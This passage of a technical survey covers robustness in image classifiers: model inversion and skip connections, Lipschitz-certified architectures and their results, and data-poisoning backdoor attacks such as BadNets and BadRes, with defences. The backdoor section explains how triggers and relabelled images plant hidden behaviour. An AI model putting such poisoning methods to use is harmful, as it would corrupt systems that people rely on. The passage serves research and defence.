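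*On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* tested ten architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets, EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The researchers removed the skip connections from one stage at a time and retrained the network. Removing the last stage's skip connections lowered attack accuracy in every architecture, but also lowered ordinary accuracy.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Attack accuracy, before and after |
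|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 94.7%, 91.4% | 90.8%, 71.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.9%, 92.4% | 83.0%, 58.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.9%, 87.7% | 74.9%, 20.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.3%, 72.1% | 77.2%, 6.8% |

A classifier that has learned less about its training data is harder to invert, so some of these drops are unrelated to the skip connections. To control for this, the researchers compared versions saved at different points in training that had equal classification accuracy. Attack accuracy was still lower by about 10 to 15 points for ResNets and EfficientNet and 30 to 35 for DenseNets.

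The last stage usually mattered most, but the researchers left out the third stage because removing its skip connections reduced accuracy too much. For ResNet-34, the paper gives two figures for the last stage, 80.6% and 71.9%, and the second stage's figure of 77.9% falls between them.

Weakening the last stage's skip connections lowers ordinary accuracy less than removing them does. In ResNet-101, multiplying their signal by 0.2 left ordinary accuracy at 93.8% and reduced attack accuracy to 71.1%. Another option is to train with all the skip connections for five epochs and then remove those in the last stage for the remaining 95. In ResNet-34, this lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.3 points and reduced attack accuracy to 81.7%.

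The researchers attribute the effect to gradients flowing back to the generator more easily through skip connections, but two of their results complicate this explanation. First, without the last stage's skip connections, the search still found faces that the classifier accepted with near certainty, although many of them did not look like the right person. The gradients were therefore strong enough to complete the search. Second, RepVGG trains with skip connections and then merges each block into a single plain convolution that computes the same function. Attack accuracy was nearly the same before and after merging (85.2% and 86.1% for the smallest version), as expected, since equal functions have equal gradients. The attack's success therefore depends on what the network learned while it had skip connections, not on whether they are still there during the attack.

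One explanation is that training with skip connections lets the last layers retain more detail about the input. Model inversion provides only indirect evidence for this, because it reconstructs typical features of a class rather than the particular input image.

### Reconstructing the input from deep layers

*Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much of an image survives. In collaborative inference, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who sees the activations can train another network to reconstruct the image. People often assume that sending activations from a deeper layer protects the image better.

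Depth alone did not prevent accurate reconstruction of the input image from a network's activations. In IR-152, a deep residual network, the mean squared error of the reconstructions stayed below 0.02, the study's threshold for high quality, up to block 48. It rose sharply at block 49, where the number of activations falls from 16,384 to 8,192. In VGG19, which has no skip connections, the error was already 0.066 at position 30 of 52 and 0.137 at position 39. Both positions have 32,768 activations, twice as many as IR-152 has at block 48, so too few activations cannot explain VGG19's higher error. The six-layer vision transformer tested in the study allowed accurate reconstruction even from its last layer, because it keeps a separate vector for every patch of the image.

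Liu and colleagues argue that protection begins where the activations stop representing the individual image and start to cluster by class. Skip connections delay this change. The device would have to hold over 78% of the parameters to reach it in a ResNet-style network, but only 2.5% in a VGG-style one. These architectures differ in more than their skip connections, but the comparison agrees with the retraining results on model inversion.

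A small perturbation of an image may not survive to a deep layer even if the image does. At block 40 of IR-152, the typical error of the reconstructions was about 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, or 16 with the researchers' best attack. That is as large as the biggest change the transfer attacks allow, so the reconstructions could look accurate even if the perturbation had disappeared.

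## Networks designed to limit perturbation growth

Designers added skip connections to make deep networks trainable, and the effect on perturbations was a by-product. Other networks are designed to limit perturbation growth. If the limit holds for every input, it rules out all successful attacks within a certain distance of the original input, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### From a Lipschitz limit to a certificate

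Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, its Lipschitz constant is K, and the top class leads the runner-up by m. A perturbation d moves the list of scores by at most K‖d‖. The most damaging move lowers the top score by some amount s and raises the runner-up's by s. That move has length √2 s and closes the gap by 2s, so each unit of movement closes at most √2 of the gap. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

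‖d‖ < m/(K√2).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Abduweili and Liu used the same rule with 0.71 in place of 1/√2. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, K = 1, and the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 1.3 and 0.8, then m = 0.5 and the radius is 0.354. The usual test radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, so this image passes at the two smaller ones. With K = 10, the radius would be 0.035 and the image would fail at all three.

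These distances are small. A perturbation of L2 size 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by only 0.65/255.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize that computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. The certificate guarantees that the network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Unlike robust accuracy, this measure does not depend on which attack is used.

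A large lead is little evidence of robustness unless the network's constant K is known. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which requires a lead of only 0.34 under the formula.

A small Lipschitz constant K does not guarantee robustness by itself, because a network with K = 1 may still give all classes nearly equal scores. Training must also make the correct class's score exceed every other score by at least K√2 times the target radius. One common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which encourages a larger gap.

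The main alternative, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. It works with any network, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and requires thousands of forward passes per image, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt*.

### Residual blocks with a limit of 1

Dividing a plain layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a stack of such layers has a constant of at most 1. An ordinary residual block is harder to limit because its constant can reach 1 + r, where r is the branch's constant. Fifty blocks with r = 0.05 have a bound of 11.5, which would cut the radius in the example from 0.354 to 0.031. If r = 1, the bound is about 10¹⁵.

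The simplest repair replaces the sum with a weighted average, (1 − t)x + t g(x), where t is between 0 and 1 and the branch g has a constant of at most 1. If e is the change in the branch's output, then

‖(1 − t)d + te‖ ≤ (1 − t)‖d‖ + t‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖.

The mixing matrices of mHC use averaging for the same reason. But averaging shrinks any component on which the skip path and the branch differ. If t = 1/2 and the branch turns a direction by 90 degrees, the gain is 0.71, and 50 such blocks multiply that direction by 3 × 10⁻⁸. Differences between classes shrink too, which reduces the lead m while the guaranteed constant stays at 1.

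*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* offers a better repair, the convex potential layer:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and the branch uses the same matrix W on the way in and, transposed, on the way out. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) gives the algorithm, and the limit follows in four steps:

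1. Near a given input, ReLU multiplies each unit by 0 or 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the layer's Jacobian is J = I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀDW.
2. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squared entries of Wv at the active units. It lies between 0 and ‖W‖², and so do the eigenvalues of WᵀDW.
3. Multiplying by 2/‖W‖² and subtracting from 1 puts the eigenvalues of J between −1 and 1.
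4. J is symmetric, so its spectral norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which is at most 1. This holds at every input, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

Because of the minus sign and the shared matrix, the change in the branch's output never has a positive component along the perturbation. The cross term that made the ordinary bound so wide is therefore zero or negative, and the factor 2/‖W‖² is just small enough for this term to cancel the remaining growth.

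In a layer with one unit and W = (3, 4), the perturbation (0.1, 0) becomes (0.028, −0.096) if the unit is active. Its length is still 0.1 because the layer reflects it. If the unit is inactive, the perturbation passes through unchanged. Layers with many units can also shrink perturbations. When all units are active, the layer removes any perturbation along a direction whose singular value is 71% of the largest.

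The skip connection also helps the network represent more functions within the limit. With a single input, W = −1 and b = 0, the layer computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which is |x|. A plain network would usually compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two weight matrices that each have norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1, and scaling the weights down to meet the limit gives only |x|/2. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a limit of 1 can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded, closed set of inputs. It is not known whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores.

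The layer estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. It uses one round per training step and 100 rounds after training. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes the factor 2/‖W‖² slightly too large, which can push the layer's constant slightly above 1.

### Orthogonal layers and matrix inequalities

Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so a network built from them comes closer to the growth its bound allows. *Parseval Networks* added a penalty that makes weights approximately orthogonal. Later designs compute an exactly orthogonal matrix from freely learned numbers. Subtracting a matrix's transpose from it gives a skew-symmetric matrix A, and the exponential of A is always orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I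 + A)⁻¹, also gives an orthogonal matrix, but requires computing an inverse.

LipNeXt changes the optimizer instead, so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Its blocks have no skip connection and no convolution:

1. Add a learned value to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split equally between the four directions, then multiply by the transpose of R.
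4. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix, add a bias, and take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Hu and colleagues prove that the only single-channel convolutions with wraparound at the edges that preserve length are shifts, with an optional change of sign. Without the shifts, the network cannot combine information from different positions, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

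Every step preserves the length of a small perturbation, except where an activation is exactly zero, so the perturbation is the same size when it leaves the stack of blocks as when it entered. Skip connections usually prevent signals from fading in deep networks, but here orthogonality does.

Another group of designs is based on semidefinite programming. LipSDP checks a matrix condition in a finished network, while these designs compute the weights from a formula that always satisfies such a condition. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) resembles the convex potential layer but gives each unit its own step size. It computes these step sizes from sums of absolute values, so it does not need power iteration. The Sandwich layer uses a similar condition without a skip connection.

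The branches of the convex potential layer and SLL have only one hidden layer, while a standard ResNet branch has two or three. In December 2025, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, extended the approach to branches of any depth. Their block multiplies the input by a matrix A on the skip path and adds the output of a branch with several inner layers. They proceed as follows:

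1. Write the slope limits of all the activation functions, together with the desired limit K for the block, as one large matrix that must be positive semidefinite.
2. Factor this matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular with ones on its diagonal and D consists of separate blocks along its diagonal. The large matrix meets the condition if every block of D does.
3. Choose the weights one layer at a time so that each block of D is positive semidefinite. The first block is K²I − AᵀA, which requires ‖A‖ ≤ K.

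One way to keep a weight matrix's spectral norm below a limit is to replace a freely learned matrix W with a multiple of W(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2), where α is positive. Before the multiplier is applied, each singular value s of W becomes s/√(α + s²), which is always below 1, so the multiplier sets the limit.

An exact identity skip does not fit this construction. If K = 1 and A = I, the first block is zero, and with two or more inner layers, the condition then forces the first inner layer's weights to be zero too. The skip path must therefore be a learned map with gains below 1, which slightly attenuates perturbations.

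Juston and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets. Those tasks are much smaller than image recognition, so the gains may not carry over to it.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Hu and colleagues compiled results for CIFAR-10 without extra training images. The three columns on the right give certified accuracy at each L2 radius.

| Design | Year | Approach | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
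|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | Orthogonal | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Convex potential layer | 2022 | Residual | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 2022 | Nearly orthogonal | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | Residual | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 2025 | Orthogonal | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | Orthogonal | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

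AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, but the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Training for a larger margin between the correct class's score and the next highest raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii, so comparing networks at a single radius can be misleading.

Training explains much of the progress. Hu and colleagues list results for seven types of layer in networks trained with extra images from a generative model. Certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. SLL, a residual design, reached 76.8% and Cayley, an orthogonal one, reached 77.7%, so the two kinds of design do about equally well under similar training. SLL's accuracy was 12 points higher than its 2023 result, even though the newer network had about a third as many parameters.

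The best CIFAR-10 results also use generated images. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated training images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy, so the larger network's advantage was mostly in clean accuracy. At a radius of 1, a LipNeXt trained for that radius reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. Even a radius of 1 is small on ImageNet, since a perturbation of that size spread evenly changes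 each input value by only 0.66/255.

Depth does not weaken these guarantees, because each layer's bound on perturbation growth is one, so the product of the bounds is also one. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes with a radius of 1 and a fixed width, certified accuracy rose from 24.7% with 16 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then levelled off. With the number of parameters fixed at a billion, 32 blocks worked best.

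Limiting perturbation growth still greatly reduces accuracy on hard tasks. The 34-layer ResNet of He and colleagues classified 75% of ImageNet images correctly in 2015, 18 points more than the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt. The difference is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the most robust adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 0.9 points above LipNeXt's best.

That adversarially trained network also classifies 75.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. Such a perturbation can reach an L2 size of 1.74, more than four times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images. The two limits are not directly comparable, because an L2 attack can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. Even so, networks resist known attacks at much larger distances than those at which anyone can prove that they resist all attacks.

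Certificates also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one certifier's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were common. They also caution that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the arithmetic as well as the theorem, because LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers.

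### Residual networks as differential equations

A residual block x + h f(x) can be read as one time step of length h for the differential equation dx/dt = f(x). The original and perturbed inputs are then two starting points. If nearby solutions of the equation converge, and h is small enough for the steps to track them, the perturbation should shrink.

All solutions of dx/dt = −10x decay to zero. An explicit step of length h, which evaluates the right-hand side at the beginning of the step, multiplies any difference between two solutions by 1 − 10h. This factor is 0.5 for h = 0.05 but −2 for h = 0.3, so with the longer step the network amplifies a perturbation that the equation would damp. An implicit step evaluates the right-hand side at the end of the step instead, which changes the factor to 1/(1 + 10h), or 0.25 for h = 0.3. Implicit steps are more stable here but require solving an equation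 at every block.

Small steps don't prevent perturbations from growing if the equation spreads nearby solutions apart. For dx/dt = x, the difference between two solutions grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each unit of time. Splitting that time into more steps brings the network's growth closer to this factor. *Towards Robust ResNet* reduced the step size h without adding blocks, which also shortens the simulated time. Its reported gain was in robustness to noise.

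The convex potential layer comes from this view. Its branch moves the signal downhill on a convex function, and two points moving continuously downhill on the same convex function never get farther apart. The factor 2/‖W‖² is the largest step length that guarantees this when the network moves the signal in discrete steps.

*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) describes networks that alternate between expanding and contracting phases. A perturbation can grow by a factor of up to e^(Ls) during an expanding phase of length s, and it shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−μt) during a contracting phase of length t. Together, the two phases have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if μt ≥ Ls. For example, if L = 1, s = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the contracting phase must last at least 2 units of time. The network's discrete steps must also be short enough to preserve this bound.

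Neural ODEs extend this idea by passing f to a numerical solver instead of using a fixed number of blocks. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) raised the main objection to claims that stable versions resist attacks. PGD depends on the gradient, so a network can look robust merely because its gradient is useless to the attacker. For example, if a network rounded its scores to the nearest 0.1, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and PGD would have no direction to follow, but the adversarial examples would still exist. Solvers that adjust their own step sizes can also make gradients inaccurate.

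Attacks that use no gradients, or that transfer from another network, can expose this problem. AutoAttack includes one gradient-free attack for this reason. The problem doesn't affect the convex potential layer's certified accuracy, which is computed without an attack. For differential-equation designs without a certificate, accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness.

### Softer limits

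Some methods only encourage low sensitivity. In *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025) randomly skip blocks during training, skipping later blocks more often. They tested a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skipped blocks | 91.00% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
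| Skipping rises linearly to 10% | 89.27% | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Lipschitz-guided skipping | 90.88% | 33.1% | 31.1% |

AutoAttack is a strong test, but there are two reasons to doubt that the gain came from a lower Lipschitz constant. With skipping, the network's measured sensitivity to small perturbations was slightly higher on average (0.0119, compared with 0.0111 without it). The derivation also contains an error. If a block has Lipschitz constant ℓ and training skips it with probability p, its expected constant is p + (1 − p)ℓ, but Nayal and colleagues use 1 − p + pℓ, which rises with p when ℓ is above 1.

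The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The formula gives skipping rates of 3%, 16% and 30% for blocks 1, 6 and 12, but the paper lists 2.5%, 4.3% and 9.9%. Even the higher rates would save about 17% of the computation, not the reported 75%. The baseline is surprisingly robust for a network with no adversarial training, which suggests a problem with the attack or its scale. Nayal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified any bound for the whole network.

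Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, change the skip connection itself. Each layer normally adds its output to its input Yₗ. They replace part of that input with the network's original input Y₀:

Yₗ₊₁ = f(Yₗ) + tY₀ + (1 − t)Yₗ.

If f has the Lipschitz constant L, an ordinary block multiplies the bound by L + 1. The modified block multiplies it by L + 1 − t and adds t, because Y₀ carries the perturbation too. Over n layers, the ratio of the new bound to the old one is roughly

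(1 − t/(L + 1))ⁿ.

For 12 layers and t = 0.5, the ratio is 0.03 if L = 1 but 0.57 if L = 10, so the change matters less when the layers are already sensitive. The ratio also compares worst-case bounds, so a small ratio does not guarantee that the actual sensitivity falls.

On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, the modified connection raised accuracy under PGD from 43.87% to 45.27% for DeiT, a small transformer, and from 45.24% to 46.15% for FAN, another transformer. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both. Abdullaev and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, and allowed pixel changes only a quarter as large as is usual for ImageNet, so they did not test these gains against a strong attack.

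Training can also penalize sensitivity directly. *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, April 2026) describes a method that adds noise to each training image and penalizes the network if its features move too far in response. A classifier then compares the features with one typical example per class. If the classifier tolerates changes of size ε in the features, and the network has a Lipschitz constant of L near the image, the whole system tolerates changes of size ε/L in the image. But training with random noise does not guarantee any value of L, because random directions are rarely the ones a network stretches most. The method was more robust than three simpler versions under FGSM, the only attack tested, but Khalid and Paaßen still consider its robustness on colour images unsatisfactory.

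### Transformers

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It averages the tokens with weights that depend on products of tokens, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the tokens. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, a and −a and all the layer's weight matrices are 1, changing the first token by a small amount δ changes its output by about δ(2a² + 1)/3. The layer therefore amplifies the change about 67 times when a = 10 and 6,667 times when a = 100.

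Layer normalization keeps tokens from growing too large, but its gain is unbounded when a token's entries are almost equal. This also weakens the theorem of Abdullaev and colleagues, which assumes that every layer has a finite constant.

Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for standard attention. One computes the attention weights from the distances between tokens, which gives a finite bound on perturbation growth, but the bound worsens with sequence length. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, compares tokens by the angle between them, replaces layer normalization with a version that only subtracts the mean, and weights its residual branches. Its main benefit is more stable training.

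No transformer has yet matched the certified radii of convolutional networks, according to Brau and colleagues. LipNeXt, the closest in design, borrows ideas from transformers and scales to billions of parameters, but it avoids the problem by replacing attention with fixed shifts. Researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits, because text has no direct equivalent of the distance between pixel values.

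## Poisoned training data and backdoors

A certificate applies to fixed weights, but an attacker can change the weights that training produces by poisoning the training data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) sorts such attacks by goal. Some make the model misclassify particular test inputs, some lower its overall accuracy, and backdoor attacks make it misclassify any input that contains a trigger.

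The standard backdoor attack, BadNets, pastes a small patch of pixels onto a few training images and changes their labels to a target class. A network trained on the resulting dataset classifies ordinary images normally but tends to assign any image with the patch to the target class. The attack success rate is usually the share of test images with the patch that the network assigns to the target class.

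### Learning a trigger and carrying it to the output

For a backdoor attack to work, the network must learn during training to associate the trigger with the target class. At test time, the trigger's effect must then reach the output and outweigh the evidence for the true class. Architecture can make either step easier or harder, so a network that amplifies small perturbations at test time is not necessarily easy to poison.

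How much a network amplifies a trigger depends heavily on its training. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested two VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same small patch added. The patch lowered the accuracy of a normally trained network from 81.4% to 77.8%. In a network trained on poisoned data, it lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 10.1%, about the level of guessing. The two networks have the same layers and connections, so the difference comes from what they learned.

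Triggers are also larger than most adversarial perturbations. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a 3×3-pixel black-and-white patch. If such a patch changes each of its 27 colour values by half the pixel range, the change has an L2 norm of 2.6, about six times the largest radius in the usual CIFAR-10 certificates. A network can therefore have a good certificate and still contain a backdoor.

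Skip connections might help a trigger by carrying an unchanged copy of it to later layers. But a plain network can learn to detect the trigger in its first layers and pass on the result, so experiments are needed to show whether the unchanged copy matters.

### Architectures at equal poisoning rates

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers. They adapted ImageNet-trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, poisoning 0.5% to 2% of the training images. VGG was usually the most vulnerable, especially on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet was the least vulnerable on all three datasets. The differences were largest at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. As the rate rose, ResNet and GoogLeNet became about as vulnerable as VGG.

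The most and least vulnerable networks are both plain. ResNet, with its skip connections, and GoogLeNet, with its parallel branches, fall between them. This is some evidence that these extra routes are not the main influence on how easily a network learns a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues suggest that capacity is the main influence, because a larger network can store more patterns, including rare ones. VGG has the most neurons of the four networks. The table uses CIFAR-10 results to test this idea. The parameter counts are for the standard ImageNet versions, and the next column includes only the trainable parameters.

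| Network | All parameters | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 144 million | about 52,000 | 93.0% | highest |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | about 172,000 | 96.9% | intermediate |
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | about 25,000 | 92.5% | intermediate |
| AlexNet | 61 million | about 55 million | 85.2% | lowest |

Capacity does not explain the ranking. AlexNet is about as large as ResNet-152 and nine times as large as GoogLeNet, yet it is less vulnerable than either. It also had about a thousand times as many trainable parameters as VGG. The researchers retrained all three of its fully connected layers, because the attack success rate was nearly 0% when they retrained only the last one.

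AlexNet and VGG end in very similar fully connected layers. The researchers suspect, but are not certain, that the placement of dropout in AlexNet interferes with learning the backdoor.

Batch normalization is another possible explanation. The researchers left the batch normalization layers trainable in the other three networks, so training could rescale channels throughout each network. AlexNet has no batch normalization, so its convolutional layers stayed fixed on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If those layers respond weakly to the trigger, later layers have little to learn from. Training all four networks from scratch on the same poisoned data would test this.

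Changing the trigger often affected the attack's success as much as changing the network. In one comparison at a poisoning rate of 1%, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, most triggers failed when placed in the corners of the image, but triggers in the middle worked on all four networks. A ranking of architectures based on one trigger may not hold for another.

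### Vision transformers

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that poisoned data can put backdoors in transformers. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) found transformers at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and slightly more vulnerable to patch triggers.

A later comparison found larger differences. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Yige Li, Jiabo He and colleagues (2024) poisoned a 20-class subset of ImageNet with several triggers at once. The table shows attack success rates when all the triggers had the same target class. Its headings give the total percentage of images poisoned.

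| Trigger | ResNet-50, 10% | ViT-Base, 10% | ResNet-50, 1% | ViT-Base, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 90.2% | 97.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| Trojan (optimized patch) | 18.6% | 43.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Blend (image laid over the whole picture) | 92.4% | 99.7% | 38.2% | 91.7% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 73.1% | 96.9% | 50.9% | 55.2% |
| Nash (photo filter) | 92.1% | 95.8% | 52.0% | 72.2% |

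They repeated the test with two other ways of assigning target classes. In total, the transformer was more vulnerable in 27 of 30 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved the Trojan trigger at the lower rate, where it hardly worked on either network.

The transformer had an important advantage, however, because the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT-Base for 5 to 10 epochs but trained ResNet-50 from scratch for 60. Clean accuracy was about 93% for the transformer and 77% for ResNet-50. This accuracy gap matters most when the attack relabels each class as the next one, because the network must then recognize the true class before it can give the attacker's answer. With this relabeling and a 10% poisoning rate, BadNets succeeded 91.6% of the time on the transformer and 47.8% on ResNet-50. Some of that difference in attack success must reflect how well each network recognized clean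 images.

A trigger designed for one architecture may also work less well on another. *IU* (2026) generated hard-to-see triggers with a convolutional network. The triggers transferred well to other convolutional networks but only partly to a vision transformer, where the attack still succeeded 75.4% of the time with 0.62% of the data poisoned.

According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on transformers. But Subramanya and colleagues found that tools for highlighting the important parts of an image pick out the trigger in transformers and not in convolutional networks. They used this to find and block the suspicious region at test time, which greatly reduced the attack success rate.

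### Damping the skip connections

Yang and colleagues tested the role of skip connections in ResNet-18 by replacing x + g(x) with γx + g(x), where γ is between 0 and 1. This weakens the skip connections, which is roughly the reverse of Wu and colleagues' Skip Gradient Method, which weakens the residual branches.

They first damped the gradients through every skip connection during training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Even a small γ had almost no effect on attack success or clean accuracy. The network could evidently learn the backdoor through its other paths, which is consistent with the success of backdoor attacks on VGG, a network without skip connections.

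They then damped the skip connection of one block at a time during inference in backdoored networks. Attack success often fell faster than clean accuracy, most clearly when they damped one block in the second stage or one in the third. The same blocks mattered for two quite different triggers, the BadNets patch and WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

Weakening skip connections during training gives different results from weakening them at inference because the network can adapt to the change only while it is training. The inference test therefore shows which routes a trained network uses, but not which routes are necessary for learning a backdoor.

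The researchers turned the inference result into a defence:

1. Retrain the suspect network on data containing a trigger of the defender's own.
2. Damp each block's skip connection in turn, and find the block where attack success falls most sharply.
3. Remove that block's skip connection from the original suspect network.
4. Fine-tune the block on clean images.

The table shows how much the last two steps contribute. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

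| Treatment | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, WaNet | GTSRB, BadNets | GTSRB, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0%, 97.0% | 91.5%, 96.8% | 98.3%, 95.4% | 96.4%, 77.5% |
| Remove the skip connection | 14.3%, 0% | 12.8%, 0% | 97.6%, 0.7% | 22.4%, 0% |
| Fine-tune the block | 91.8%, 96.7% | 91.1%, 93.5% | 98.3%, 95.1% | 99.2%, 45.1% |
| Both | 89.1%, 0.3% | 88.8%, 0.4% | 99.6%, 0.3% | 99.4%, 9.7% |

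The two steps together work well, though they lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points. On its own, removing the skip connection reduces attack success on CIFAR-10 to zero, but it also ruins the network. A network that gives nearly every image the same label has an attack success rate of zero unless that label is the target, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that the skip connection carries the trigger. The best evidence is the BadNets result on GTSRB, where removing the connection nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

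The defence may simply work because removing a skip connection severely disrupts the block, and fine-tuning on clean images then rebuilds it without the trigger. Disrupting the block's convolutional weights instead might have the same effect, and testing this would show whether removing the skip connection in particular matters. The study also tested only four standard attacks, none of them designed to get past this defence.

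### BadRes

In *BadRes*, Mingrui He, Tianyu Chen and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that residual connections are a fundamental weakness because they carry triggers intact to the last layers. Their attacker controls both the architecture and the training data. In one layer of a vision transformer, the attacker replaces x + f(x) with f(x) − αx, where α is usually 0.5, and then trains the network with 10% of the images poisoned.

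The table shows attack success rates on a small sample of ImageNet. BadNets used the same triggers as BadRes but did not change the architecture. Blended attacks spread a faint trigger over the whole image.

| Network | BadRes | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 100% | 84.3% | 98.2% |
| BEiT | 90.7% | 73.9% | 93.8% |
| DeiT | 100% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The altered layer made the patch trigger more effective in all three networks, although in BEiT it lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 83.0%. Fine-tuning on clean images left the success rate of BadRes above 90% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but reduced that of BadNets to around 40% and that of the blended attack to around 20%.

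However, these results do not support the explanation. If a trigger changes the layer's input by d and the output of f by e, the altered layer's output changes by e − 0.5d. The direct copy of the trigger is halved and reversed in sign. Since BadRes weakens the direct route, any amplification has to come from what f learns.

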